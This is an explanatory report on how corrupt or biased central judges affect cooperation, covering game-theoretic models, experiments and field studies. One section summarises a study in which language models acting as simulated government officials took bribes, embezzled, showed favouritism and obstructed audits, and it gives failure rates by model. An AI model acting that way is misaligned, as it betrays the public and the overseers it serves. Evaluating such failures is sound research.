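Kessinger and Plotkin divide the population into K groups whose members agree among themselves but not with outsiders. Under Stern Judging with 2% errors, discriminators are in good standing with 98% of their own group and 50% of everyone else. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and people deal with insiders and outsiders equally often and for the same stakes. At b = 5 and c = 1, they earn an average of 2.96 without a central judge and 3.92 with one. The central judge therefore adds only 0.96 per person, about a quarter of what it was worth before.

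A tax of 10% of that amount funds about a quarter of the salary, so a bribe costs about a quarter as much. At Nβ = 5, a briber pays 0.48 and earns 4.52, while an honest taxpayer keeps 3.82. The b/c needed to keep bribers out rises from 3.7 to 14.2. Nβ would have to exceed 12, instead of 3.8, to protect cooperation at b/c = 5.

With local consensus, only a low tax is needed to support the central judge, so defectors who evade the tax without bribing anyone are easy to resist. However, a small bribe is also enough to corrupt the judge.

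Adding groups can strengthen the central judge's position, because as K grows, people deal mostly with outsiders and local agreement becomes less useful. With ten groups that mix freely, cooperation without a central judge needs a b/c of about 5.8. It would fail at b/c = 5, so the judge is again worth the full 3.92.

Kessinger and Plotkin also warn of a death spiral. If a whole group stops paying, the judge's salary falls by a fraction 1/K, which makes it easier for members of the other groups to bribe their way into good standing. The group that stopped paying loses its reputation with outsiders but can compensate by dealing mostly with its own members.

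### When some people have more at stake

Everyone in the model has the same opportunities and the same income from helping, which Kessinger and Plotkin acknowledge as a limitation. They also say that their analysis favours the view that inequality causes corruption over the reverse. A model in which everyone is equal cannot show that by itself, but it does suggest how inequality might cause corruption.

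The price of a bribe depends on the judge's salary, but a good name is worth more to a buyer with more at stake. Suppose the benefits and costs of all one person's dealings are k times as large as everyone else's, and the tax is the same for everyone. With b/c = 5, Nβ = 5 and a 10% tax, bribery is profitable for that person once k exceeds about 1.45.

Cooperation need not collapse when the judge takes bribes. People with ordinary stakes would lose by copying the bribe, so bribery stays among the wealthy. If the wealthy are few, the rest of the population keeps helping one another and paying the tax, while also helping a small class of people who give nothing back.

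### Judges who demand payment from honest people

In the bribery model, people bribe judges only to get good verdicts they don't deserve. But judges can also threaten a bad verdict against people who have done nothing wrong. The victim of a bad verdict loses a benefit of 5 until the next chance to recover, so an honest person has good reason to pay.

The effect on cooperation depends on whether the judge's verdicts still reflect conduct. If the judge demands a payment from everyone who has earned a good verdict but still condemns people who wrongly refuse to help, the payment works like an extra tax. After the 10% tax, discriminators keep 3.53 and a defector earns about 0.2, so the judge could take roughly 3.3 from each discriminator per round before defection became more attractive. Cooperation could therefore survive even if the judge took nearly all of its proceeds. *Evolving Righteousness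 in a Corrupt World* describes an earlier model in which corruption also stabilised cooperation, by offsetting what punishers spent on punishing.

If the judge instead clears anyone who pays, reputation no longer depends on conduct. People who pay and help earn less than people who pay and refuse to help, so helping disappears.

Audits that would stop a single bribe do little against extortion on this scale. A judge of 1,000 people could collect about 3,300 in one round, compared with a salary of 392. Even certain dismissal would not deter a judge who expected fewer than about eight more rounds in the job. The main safeguard is that victims of extortion have a reason to report it, whereas both parties to a bribe want to keep it quiet.

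Someone might also bribe the judge to give a rival a bad reputation. In a large population playing the donation game, nobody gains much from a stranger's bad reputation, so there is no motive to do this in the model, but traders competing for the same customers would have one. If the judge faces the same risk of dismissal, ruining a rival's reputation for one round costs 1.96 units and does 5 units of damage.

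Cooperation can withstand a good deal of paid slander. If slander struck 20% of people at random each round, the b/c needed against ordinary defectors would rise only from 1.04 to 1.31. The larger danger is that honest people would lose so much to slander that buying a good reputation became more attractive. If a bribe also protected its buyer from slander, the b/c needed to keep bribers out at Nβ = 5 would rise from 3.7 to about 11.

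### Judges who live on fees

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) studied a different way of funding a judge. They examined the law merchant, a system of private judges who, by their account, enforced commercial law before the rise of the state. Merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs dealt with many people they would rarely meet again, and keeping track of everyone's past conduct would have been too expensive.

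In the model, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether a prospective partner has an unpaid judgment on record. Only a trader who has paid for this check can complain to the judge if the partner cheats. A cheat who refuses to pay damages goes on the record, and later traders who check it avoid him. Traders therefore have a reason to consult the judge, report cheating and pay what they owe, without anyone needing to know the whole community's history.

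A judge who keeps such a record could extort money from an honest trader by threatening a false entry, but fees give the judge a reason not to. If a trader would otherwise pay 0.2 per round for 20 more rounds, driving the trader away loses the judge 4 in fees. The judge then loses overall by extorting less than 4, and loses much more if other traders hear about it and leave too.

This works only if traders can leave. A merchant with no other fair to go to will pay, and so will anyone under a judge funded by a compulsory tax. The tax prevents people from using the judge's services for free, but it also means they can't punish a bad judge by taking their business elsewhere.

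The historical example is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, rather than private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. The incentive argument can still be sound, but the fairs' success is poor evidence that fee-paid private judges stayed honest.

### What happens when people can check the judge

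*Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models what happens when people can find out whether a judge is corrupt and walk away. Two players pay a fee f to an umpire before a donation game. An honest umpire fines anyone who refuses to help, while a corrupt one takes a smaller bribe B instead. Before playing, either player can spend h to learn which kind of umpire they have. Players copy higher-earning players, and umpires copy higher-earning umpires. The incentives to watch the judge and to walk away also apply to a shared judge who assigns reputations, but the model's thresholds do not, because its umpires impose fines instead.

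When all the judges are honest, checking them wastes money, so cooperators who trust the judge do better than cooperators who check. Corrupt judges can then increase unnoticed. Once they are common, defectors spread, because a bribe costs less than helping. Cooperators who check the judge and refuse to play under a corrupt one then do better than those who trust.

In one set of simulations, f and B were both 0.2 and h was 0.1. The model's equations imply that, under corrupt umpires, the population settles at three quarters cautious cooperators and one quarter defectors who don't check. A corrupt umpire then earns an average of 0.05 per game, because most pairs include someone who walks away. An honest umpire would earn 0.4. Honest umpires then spread, checking becomes wasteful again, and the cycle restarts.

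Over time, these simulations averaged 2.15 honest umpires for every corrupt one. With larger populations or more random experimentation, the swings could die down to a steady level of corruption, but it did not disappear. Lee and colleagues found similar cycles with a single umpire who chose honesty or corruption depending on which paid better at the time.

The audit rate β in the tax model stays the same even through long periods in which auditors find nothing, and nobody pays for the audits. If auditors instead cut back when all seems well, as the players here do, Nβ falls just when cooperation looks most secure. Anyone designing safeguards has to work out how to keep auditors working and who checks them.

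Recovery in the umpire model also depends on the price of information, h. Honest umpires can return only if h is below the square root of f(f + B), or about 0.28 with these fees and bribes. Above that, too few players check, and a corrupt umpire earns more than an honest one.

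## What do experiments show about cooperation under corrupt authorities?

The experiments below test the bribery models only indirectly, because the corrupt authorities in them punish people, inspect factories or run ministries rather than judge reputations. They do measure how people behave around a corrupt authority, which the models have to assume. In a direct test, people would play a donation game in which everyone sees the same judge's verdicts and players can pay the judge for a good one. The experimenters would vary how often an audit catches the judge and how much the judge then loses.

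### Giving a corrupt leader more power

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) treats bribery as small-scale cooperation, in which two people help each other at everyone else's expense. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois, Pourahmadi and Henrich, 2017) reports an earlier experiment that tested how much damage this does.

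The experiments used a public goods game, in which each player has ten points to keep or put into a common pool. Every point in the pool gives each member of the group either 0.3 or 0.6 points, depending on the version. In a group of five at the lower rate, a player who contributes a point loses 0.7 points, while the group as a whole receives 1.5. Each player therefore earns more by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

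The game had a leader who could spend tax points on punishing players to keep contributions up. Each tax point a weak leader spent took one point from the punished player, and each one a strong leader spent took three. The software picked a new leader at random every round. In the bribery version, players could also offer points to the leader personally, though the instructions never called this a bribe. For each player, the leader then chose whether to accept the offer, punish the player or do nothing.

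In the experiment, 274 people in Canada, with an average age of 21, played in groups of four to seven. Each group kept the same leader strength and rate of return throughout and played four of five versions of the game in random order. When players could bribe the leader, average contributions fell by 25%, or about 1.4 of the ten points.

Leaders can gain more from bribes than from contributions to the pool. Suppose four players each move one point from the pool to the leader. The leader gains 4 points and loses only 1.2 from the pool at the lower rate of return, or 2.4 at the higher rate. A self-interested leader should punish people for offering the leader too little, not for contributing too little to the group, and a leader who punishes harder can extract more. Muthukrishna and his colleagues predicted that stronger leaders would raise contributions when bribery was impossible and lower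 them when it was possible.

As predicted, stronger leaders clearly lowered contributions when bribery was possible, but they barely produced the predicted increase when it was not. The odds of accepting a bribe were about 2.1 times as high for strong leaders as for weak ones (95% interval 1.2 to 3.4).

This result is consistent with the theory that a higher salary makes a tax-funded judge more expensive to bribe, because the theory applies only if the judge can lose the salary. The leaders in this experiment faced no audits or dismissal, and a new leader took over at random regardless of what the previous one had done.

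Contributions did not collapse, even though nothing deterred the leaders. Strong leaders punished low contributors as well as people who withheld bribes. If everyone had cared only about points, they would have punished people only for withholding bribes. Muthukrishna and his colleagues attribute the difference to norms that people brought with them from outside the laboratory. Their evidence on where such norms come from is mixed. The odds of a leader accepting a bribe rose by a factor of about 1.2 with each standard deviation increase in players' exposure to corrupt countries, measured by where they had lived, though this effect was only just distinguishable from zero. The odds fell by about a third with each standard deviation increase in the corruption of the countries players' families came from.

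Ten rounds also leave little time for people to copy those who earn more, so the experiment can't show how a population would eventually behave.

### What happens when people learn about the corruption

The experimenters also tried to reduce bribery by making it visible. Under partial transparency, players saw how much the leader had contributed to the pool. Under full transparency, they also saw an anonymous list of every player's contribution and bribe, and how the leader responded.

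The table gives the changes in contributions in standard deviations. One standard deviation is about 3.3 points. The bribery column compares the bribery game with the version without bribery, and the transparency columns compare each remedy with the ordinary bribery game.

| Leader and return on contributions | Effect of bribery | Effect of partial transparency | Effect of full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
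| Weak leader, low return | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong leader, low return | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak leader, high return | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong leader, high return | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

When returns were low, full transparency recovered almost 90% of the loss under strong leaders but none of it under weak leaders. Partial transparency under weak leaders made matters worse.

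The evidence that transparency backfires is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from one comparison out of eight, and the drop was about a third of a point. If transparency had no effect anywhere, eight tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. The finding that full transparency helps in some settings and not in others has much stronger support.

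Muthukrishna suggests that in a poor setting with weak leaders, people learn from transparency how much to pay in bribes. That can't explain the drop under partial transparency, which did not reveal any bribes. The 2017 paper's explanation fits better. Weak leaders cannot raise contributions by punishing people, so they have little reason to contribute themselves, and players who see their leader give almost nothing take it as a sign that giving is foolish.

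The experimenters also required leaders to put all their points into the pool, a rule loosely modelled on Singapore's practice of linking ministers' pay to economic growth. The rule could backfire in the same setting, but they treat this result with caution because one person's forced contribution is a large share of a small group's pool.

News of corruption might also make people trust one another less. *Corrupt third parties undermine trust and prosocial behaviour between people* (Spadaro, Molho and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five online studies with 1,808 people in the United States.

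In two of the studies, participants watched what they believed were two other people playing ten rounds of a dice game. The first player rolled a die and reported the number. The second player then rolled in private and earned money only by reporting the same number. An honest second player would match about 1.7 times per game on average, and would match all ten times in about one of every 60 million games. Participants saw the second player match either once or all ten times.

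Participants then decided how much to give a stranger while the second player from the dice game watched as a punisher, who could pay to reduce their earnings. They also rated their trust in the stranger from 1 to 7.

Participants trusted the stranger less when the punisher had cheated. In the first study, which used a trust game, average trust was 4.50 with a corrupt punisher and 4.80 in the other conditions combined. In the second, which used a prisoner's dilemma, it was 4.91 with a corrupt punisher and 5.22 with an honest one. The standardised differences were 0.22 and 0.23. With differences this small, a random person from the honest condition would report more trust than a random person from the corrupt condition only about 56% of the time.

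Participants recognized the cheating, but it had little effect on their trust in a stranger. In the first study, they rated the punisher's dishonesty at 5.60 out of 7 after ten matches and 1.55 after one, yet trust shifted by only about 0.3 points.

The evidence on giving is weaker still. Spadaro and colleagues estimated how much corruption reduced trust and how strongly trust was associated with giving, then used both estimates to calculate how much corruption reduced giving by lowering trust. This indirect effect was about 2 cents out of a possible 50 in the trust game and 1.8 lottery tickets out of 100 in the prisoner's dilemma. The main paper does not compare total giving under honest and corrupt punishers. The method also assumes that trust causes giving, but people who are generous for other reasons may report more trust.

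It is also unclear whether the corruption has to involve the authority to lower trust. In a control condition in the first study, participants watched someone cheat and then played under a different punisher, about whom they knew nothing. Trust in this condition did not clearly differ from trust under an honest punisher, but the result was close to the usual cutoff for significance (P = 0.058), so watching anybody cheat might lower trust a little.

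In the other three studies, participants played the dice game themselves with a real partner, who later became the punisher. In two of these, every false match also took money from a shared fund, which went either to all participants or to an environmental charity. The more dishonest people thought their partner had been, the less they trusted a stranger (combined correlation of −0.40).

That correlation is much stronger than the effect in the two controlled experiments, which is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.11. Experiencing cheating first-hand may matter more than watching it. But the experimenters did not control who cheated in these studies, and the correlation is with how dishonest the partner seemed, so a suspicious person might distrust both the partner and the stranger. These studies also used a dictator game, in which the stranger receives whatever the participant gives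 and cannot betray anyone, so a low trust rating may reflect a general lack of goodwill.

People might also give less because they expect a corrupt punisher to leave selfishness unpunished. Spadaro and colleagues tested this explanation in the two studies with a shared fund and found support for it in only one.

If the effect on trust is real, people might cooperate somewhat less when they learn that a judge is dishonest, even if the verdicts are still accurate. The punisher in these studies had cheated in an unrelated game and took no bribes for punishing or sparing anyone. The models of a shared judge leave out this effect because people in them respond to verdicts and payoffs, so a judge's character matters only when it affects the verdicts. On these figures, the loss of cooperation would be small at first, and none of the five studies followed people long enough to see whether it grows.

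### When the people being judged pay the judge

A pollution auditor is closer to a shared judge than a punishing leader is, because the auditor issues verdicts that a regulator acts on. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

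The reform assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors must therefore have cleared at least 88% of the plants that broke this limit. If a shared judge in the donation game had this false clearance rate and never condemned the innocent, its discriminating power would be at most 0.12, and cooperation would need a benefit-to-cost ratio above about 8.4.

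The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system.

Industrial plants in Gujarat paid the auditors who inspected them, whereas a trader in the law merchant model pays to learn about someone else. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client, so the ordinary fee worked much like a bribe. The experiment paid auditors centrally and assigned them at random, so a plant could no longer drop an auditor for reporting a violation. Repeat measurements also made false reports riskier.

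The experiment made these changes all at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. It also provides little evidence about cooperation among strangers, because the plants cut pollution to avoid trouble with a regulator and did not depend on help from others who had seen the verdict. But it is the best evidence here that changing a judge's incentives can change the verdicts and the conduct of the people judged.

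### Language models in government roles

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether language models follow institutional rules when they hold public office in a simulation. An AI official might seem less open to corruption than a human one because it has no family to enrich and doesn't spend a salary. Governments have begun to use AI for narrow administrative work such as procurement and compliance.

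Each model played every institution in a government, such as the treasury, the central bank and parliament. The agents read about recent events, sent messages and took actions, while another program worked out the consequences. The researchers compared three authority structures:

- The communist template had 21 institutions and concentrated power in the executive.
- The socialist template had 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a national labour council.
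- The federal template had 28, with separate branches of government and an audit office.

These are loose sketches, not models of real countries. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the transcripts for 14 kinds of abuse, including bribery, theft, favouritism and obstruction of audits. A run counted as a governance failure if the grader found at least one sufficiently serious case of abuse. Severe core corruption required a higher severity score and one of eight more direct abuses, such as bribery or embezzlement.

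The table gives the percentage of runs with any governance failure, followed by the percentage with severe core corruption. The Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba, listed by number of parameters.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88 / 50 | 30 / 10 | 75 / 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 40 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 100 / 60 | 70 / 30 | 90 / 50 |
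| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100 / 70 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 / 80 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that authority structure matters more than the choice of model, except for saturated models, which already fail in every run. This conclusion depends heavily on which models are excluded. With only GPT-5 mini and Claude, the average failure rate ranges from 20% to 78% across structures, while the two models average 43% and 64%. Adding the smallest Qwen model makes the two effects about equal. With all six models, the average ranges from 68% to 89% across structures and from 43% to 100% across models, so the choice of model matters more.

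It is reasonable to exclude saturated models, because a model that always fails cannot show whether one structure is better than another. But this limits the conclusion to very few models. The severe cases don't help much either, although they leave more room for differences. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse under the socialist template than under the other two.

The results don't fit well with the researchers' other suggestion, that more capable models overwhelm the effect of institutions. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had fewer severe failures than the 4-billion one, and the two commercial models, probably more capable than any of the Qwen models here, failed least often.

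The 28,112 transcript segments come from only 180 runs, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and structure. GPT-5 mini's 30% failure rate under the socialist template represents three failures in ten runs, with a 95% interval of 7% to 65%. Some differences are still too large to attribute easily to chance. Claude failed in eight of ten federal runs and one of ten socialist runs, and a gap at least that large would occur about once in 180 times if the two structures were equally risky.

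Even so, the reason the socialist template was safer is unclear. The researchers credit distributed authority and collective oversight, but the federal template also divides power, and Claude did worst under it. The templates also differ in their economies, roles and number of agents. GPT-5 mini showed a broadly similar pattern after the researchers removed the political labels, so the word "communist" is less likely to be responsible.

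Another problem is that a model did the grading. At least three people checked each of 200 random segments. The model's corruption flags matched the majority view 82% of the time and caught 74% of the segments that people considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that the failure rates they report are slightly too low.

That inference works for segments but may not hold for whole runs, because one false alarm makes a run count as a failure. An average run has about 156 segments. If the grader wrongly flagged one in 200 innocent segments, with independent errors, about 54% of clean runs would count as failures. The actual false alarm rate was probably lower, at least in some settings, because nine of Claude's ten socialist runs passed with no qualifying flags.

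The grader might also count corruption in the story as corruption by the agents. One of the study's examples of bribery describes black-market fuel syndicates bribing transport officers. An agent that reported or invented such an event could make its government look corrupt without taking a bribe itself.

Even if the grading were perfect, the simulations would still measure only whether officials misbehave. They contain no population of citizens who might stop helping one another as a result. They also do not vary the size of a bribe or the chance of being caught, so they can't show how large a bribe would lead a language model to sell a verdict.

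The study gives little guidance on prevention. The researchers say that light safeguards reduced risk in some settings, and they describe a charter that requires agents to refuse bribes, disclose conflicts of interest, cite rules and avoid collusion. But they do not report failure rates with and without the charter, and they mark every row of their planned comparison of safeguards as not run.

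## What happens when the judge is biased against a group?

Bias against a group can't spread by imitation the way bribes and tricks can, so it does a different kind of damage. A biased judge may apply the same rule to everyone but make more mistakes about one group's members. Or the judge may treat the same act differently depending on whether the donor and recipient belong to the same group.

### When the judge makes more mistakes about one group

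A judge whose error rates differ between groups has a different discriminating power for each group. Members of a group therefore gain by helping only if b/c is above 1/(1 − u − v), where u and v are the judge's error rates for that group. The worked cases below are this report's own calculations and assume a large population of discriminators who meet at random under Stern Judging.

Suppose 10% of the population belongs to a minority, and b = 5 and c = 1. The judge clears 2% of wrong conduct in both groups, but condemns 2% of right conduct in the majority and 30% in the minority. The majority then keeps helping if b/c is above 1.04, and the minority if it is above 1.47. Both thresholds are far below the actual ratio of 5, so both groups keep helping.

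Majority and minority members don't benefit equally from cooperation. About 95% of the population is in good standing, so everyone donates in about 95% of their turns and gives up 0.95 per round. A majority member is in good standing 98% of the time, receives 4.90 and nets 3.95. A minority member is in good standing 70% of the time, receives 3.50 and nets 2.55, about 65% as much as a majority member.

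| False condemnation of the minority | Minority payoff | Majority payoff | Population average | b/c the minority needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 2.55 | 3.95 | 3.81 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 1.57 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 2.08 |
| 75% | 0.34 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 4.35 |

Minority members keep helping until the judge condemns about 78% of their right conduct. By then they earn only about 5% of what the majority earns, but a minority member who stopped helping would do no better. When the judge condemns 75% of their right conduct, the minority has lost 91% of its payoff, but the population's average payoff has fallen by only 7%.

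The majority also has no material reason to complain. Its members do slightly better under the biased judge than under a fair one, because they can refuse help to more people without losing their own good standing.

Inequality is worse when the benefit of being helped is smaller. With a benefit of b = 2 and a false condemnation rate of 30%, minority members earn about 44% of what the majority earns. Both groups bear the same cost of helping, and that cost takes up a larger share of a smaller benefit.

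This kind of bias is hard to resist under Stern Judging, where refusing to help anyone in bad standing counts as good, even if the judge has wrongly condemned them. Suppose a majority donor meets a minority member and knows that the judge got the verdict wrong. A donor who refuses loses nothing and gets a good verdict 98% of the time. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by 1 and cuts the chance of a good verdict to 2%, which loses another 4.8 in expected benefits. Under Simple Standing, the donor would lose only the 1 from helping, because helping people in bad standing counts as good.

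### When the minority gives up

If b/c is 1.5, minority members gain by helping as long as the judge condemns no more than about 31% of their right conduct. At 35%, they would need a b/c of about 1.59 to gain by helping, while the majority would still need only 1.04.

With b = 1.5 and c = 1, a minority member who helps at the 35% rate earns 0.03 per round, while one who never helps earns 0.08. If minority members copy one another, they all stop helping. The majority keeps helping, but its payoff falls from 0.52 to 0.43 because a tenth of the population has stopped. Everyone would earn 0.49 under a fair judge, so the majority would now gain from fixing the bias.

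By this point, the bias is also harder to detect. While minority members were still helping, every bad verdict against them was a mistake. Once they refuse everyone, only about 4% of the bad verdicts against them are mistakes, so an auditor who checked a sample would conclude that the judge was harsh on the minority because its members behaved badly. To detect the bias, the auditor would have to look at how the judge treats the few minority members whose conduct is right.

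Partly correcting the judge's bias may not get the minority to start helping again. A good reputation is now worth less to them because it brings help only from the majority. They stopped helping when the rate of false condemnation passed 31%, but it would have to fall below about 24% before a minority member gained by helping again. Fully correcting the bias would work, because the majority is large enough to reward anyone who starts helping.

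The size of the group matters too. At b/c = 1.5, the majority keeps helping only while discriminators make up more than about 69% of the population. If the judge drove a group of 35% into defection, a good reputation would be worth too little for everyone else to keep helping, and cooperation would collapse in the whole population. At b/c = 5, everyone else would keep helping as long as the group that defected was smaller than about 79% of the population.

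All this assumes that people copy members of their own group. If they copied successful people from either group, the outcome would depend on the judge's average discriminating power, which is about 0.93 in this example. Defection wouldn't spread, and minority members would go on helping even though each would earn more by stopping. Theorists use both assumptions, and which is more realistic probably depends on whether people compare themselves mainly with others like them.

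Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, found a similar split in a model of online services. The model has 40 providers, half from a dominant group and half from a marginalised one. A provider earns 1.2 per job and can spend 1 of it on doing the job well. Users rate all good work by dominant providers as good, but wrongly rate some good work by marginalised providers as bad. The platform shows each new user a list of providers and guarantees that a certain number of them have good ratings.

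The judge misreported 30% of the marginalised group's good work, and the list had ten places. When five places were reserved for providers with good ratings, the dominant group mostly worked hard and the marginalised group did not. When all ten were reserved, both groups mostly worked hard. Reserving more places made a good rating more valuable, which made up for the weaker incentive to work hard that the bias had created.

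But favouring good ratings also sends work away from people whose ratings are unfairly low. Past a certain point, favouring good ratings more strongly improved users' experience but made the two groups' earnings less equal. Smit and Santos addressed this by reserving some of the well-rated places for marginalised providers. On a list of 20, the best number of reserved places rose from 3 to 9 as the misreporting rate rose from 15% to 50%. Users' experience barely changed, because one hard-working provider had replaced another. Reserving places also helped when the platform had only a rough estimate of the bias.

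In the model, users can't see a provider's group when they choose, but on real platforms they often can. Smit and Santos cite findings that Airbnb hosts accepted guests with Black-sounding names 16% less often than guests with White-sounding names. Such findings show that users discriminate, but they don't measure how often a rating is wrong, which is the number needed for the model.

### When the rule depends on who is dealing with whom

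In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos studied double standards. Their population is split into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%. Its members play the donation game with public verdicts, which could come from a central judge. A norm combines one rule for judging dealings within a group with another for dealings between groups. There are 16 possible rules for each, which makes 256 norms. Each group follows one of 16 strategies, which can depend on the recipient's standing and on whether the recipient is an outsider. Smit and Santos checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and the two groups' strategies to find those that a rare deviant could not invade.

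The study measured cooperation as the chance that a donor helps in a random encounter, and fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. A population in which nobody helps anybody therefore has no cooperation but counts as perfectly fair.

A minority's cooperation is never stable when the majority always defects, though the majority can keep cooperating when the minority always defects. The difference arises because a good name is worth more when more people cooperate. If only a 10% minority cooperates, a good name brings help in one encounter out of ten, so at b = 5 it is worth 0.5, less than the cost of helping. If only the majority cooperates, it is worth 4.5. With random mixing, a 10% minority would need a b/c above 10 to sustain cooperation by itself, whatever rule the judge used. A minority close to half the population, or one whose members dealt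 mostly with each other, would need much less.

Under some double standards, the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. Others kept cooperation high and fair. The most successful norms all used Stern Judging or Simple Standing within groups, and one of the same two rules between groups. A judge can therefore be stricter about some interactions than others without harming anyone, as long as both rules reward helping people in good standing and accept refusals to help people in bad standing.

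The table shows some of the results at b/c = 10 with 1% errors. The learning columns come from a separate simulation, described below.

| Rule within groups | Rule between groups | Cooperation (stability analysis) | Cooperation (learning agents) | Fairness (stability analysis) | Fairness (learning agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Stern Judging | 97% | 65% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Stern Judging | Simple Standing | 97% | 61% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
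| Stern Judging | Shunning | 97% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Shunning | Stern Judging | 85% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Simple Standing | Simple Standing | 97% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Image Scoring | Stern Judging | 0% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.74 |

It is hard to tell from the rules alone which group a biased judge will hurt. Shunning, which condemns anyone who deals with a person in bad standing, barely hurts the minority when the judge applies it to dealings between groups, even though these make up 90% of a minority member's encounters. Solving the model's equations for this case gives 96% of the minority in good standing, against 98% of the majority. The effect is small because nearly all the outsiders whom minority members meet are in good standing.

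When the judge applies Shunning within groups, the majority is worse off, with about 84% of its members in good standing compared with 98% of the minority. One mistaken verdict puts a majority member in bad standing, and whoever meets that person next also falls into bad standing. Most of those people are also in the majority, so bad standing spreads mainly within that group.

A stable outcome may still be hard to reach. Smit and Santos also simulated 50 learning agents, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. Each agent kept a running score for helping and for refusing in each situation, based on past results, and usually took the action with the higher score. They ran the simulation 50 times for each norm, with 250,000 encounters per run.

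The learning agents achieved fair cooperation under far fewer norms than the stability analysis had allowed. Among the 16 pairings of the four familiar norms, only Stern Judging for all interactions combined a cooperation rate above 50% with fairness above 0.75. Cooperation under Simple Standing fell from 97% to 9%, about the same rate as under norms that cannot support cooperation. The remaining cooperation probably came from agents trying actions at random, which they did 10% of the time.

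Cooperation under Stern Judging fell from 97% to an average of 65% when agents had to learn, a substantial drop that Smit and Santos describe as losing very little. They also found that at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, learning agents often reached cooperation only if some of them started out cooperating. Chance may explain some of the low fairness scores. Learning agents scored only 0.71 under Image Scoring for all dealings, even though that rule ignores group membership. It produced almost no cooperation, and with five minority agents earning very little, chance differences can produce a ratio like that. The score of 0.54 for Stern Judging within groups and Simple Standing between them is stronger evidence of unequal treatment, because those agents cooperated in most encounters.

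### Does a central judge cure favouritism?

People can also favour their own group even when nobody is biased. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012), each group has its own judge. All the judges apply the same norm to everyone, and donors look only at the recipient's standing. But the judges make mistakes independently, and each group hears only its own judge's verdicts.

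Under Stern Judging, people almost always end up in good standing with their own group, but half the time with everyone else, for the same reason that private assessment fails. The gap is much smaller under Simple Standing. If the error rate is 2% and half of all encounters are within the group, outsiders are in good standing about 94% of the time.

This kind of favouritism disappears when everyone uses the same judge. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) compared one judge for everybody, one judge per group and fully private opinions. People helped their own group more than outsiders only when each group had its own judge.

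The benefit of a central judge is large enough to outweigh a moderate bias. In the earlier example of two equal groups, with b = 5, c = 1 and 2% errors, everyone earned 2.96 without a central judge. Suppose one judge serves both groups but condemns too many members of one of them. By this report's calculation, even that group earns more than 2.96 as long as the judge condemns less than about 23% of the group's right conduct. A minority might therefore reasonably accept a judge it knows to be somewhat biased, so its acceptance is not evidence that it is treated fairly.

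But a central judge removes only the favouritism that comes from disagreement. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, found favouritism in a model where the groups have no such disagreements. People know the individual standing of members of their own group but see each outside group as having a single reputation, which is the same for all outsiders. Three rules produce the verdicts:

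- one for how members treat each other
- one for how a group judges its own members' treatment of outsiders
- one for how outsiders judge the group as a whole

Masuda searched every combination of these rules with every strategy and found 270 that were stable and produced full cooperation inside groups. Of these, 240 had no cooperation between groups, and 18 had full cooperation between them. The model doesn't simulate how a population would arrive at any of these combinations, so these counts don't show that favouritism is more likely.

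Complete favouritism always required a double standard. For example, a group might condemn a member for refusing to help a fellow member in good standing but accept the same refusal towards an outsider. When Masuda made all three rules the same, only full cooperation was stable, and only under Stern Judging or Simple Standing. A central judge would therefore end this favouritism only by applying one rule to everyone, and a judge who kept the double standard would spread it to the whole population.

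Some evidence suggests that people judge this way. Masuda cites an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people punished a selfish member of their own group more when the victim was also a member than when the victim was an outsider. A shared judge may apply the same double standard if it is a person from such a community or learns from the community's past verdicts.

Pooling everyone's experience doesn't remove prejudice. In *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2023), Stewart and Raihani modelled people who decide whether to help a stranger based on their experience of the stranger's group. When people used the whole population's average experience instead of their own, their stereotypes became less favourable.

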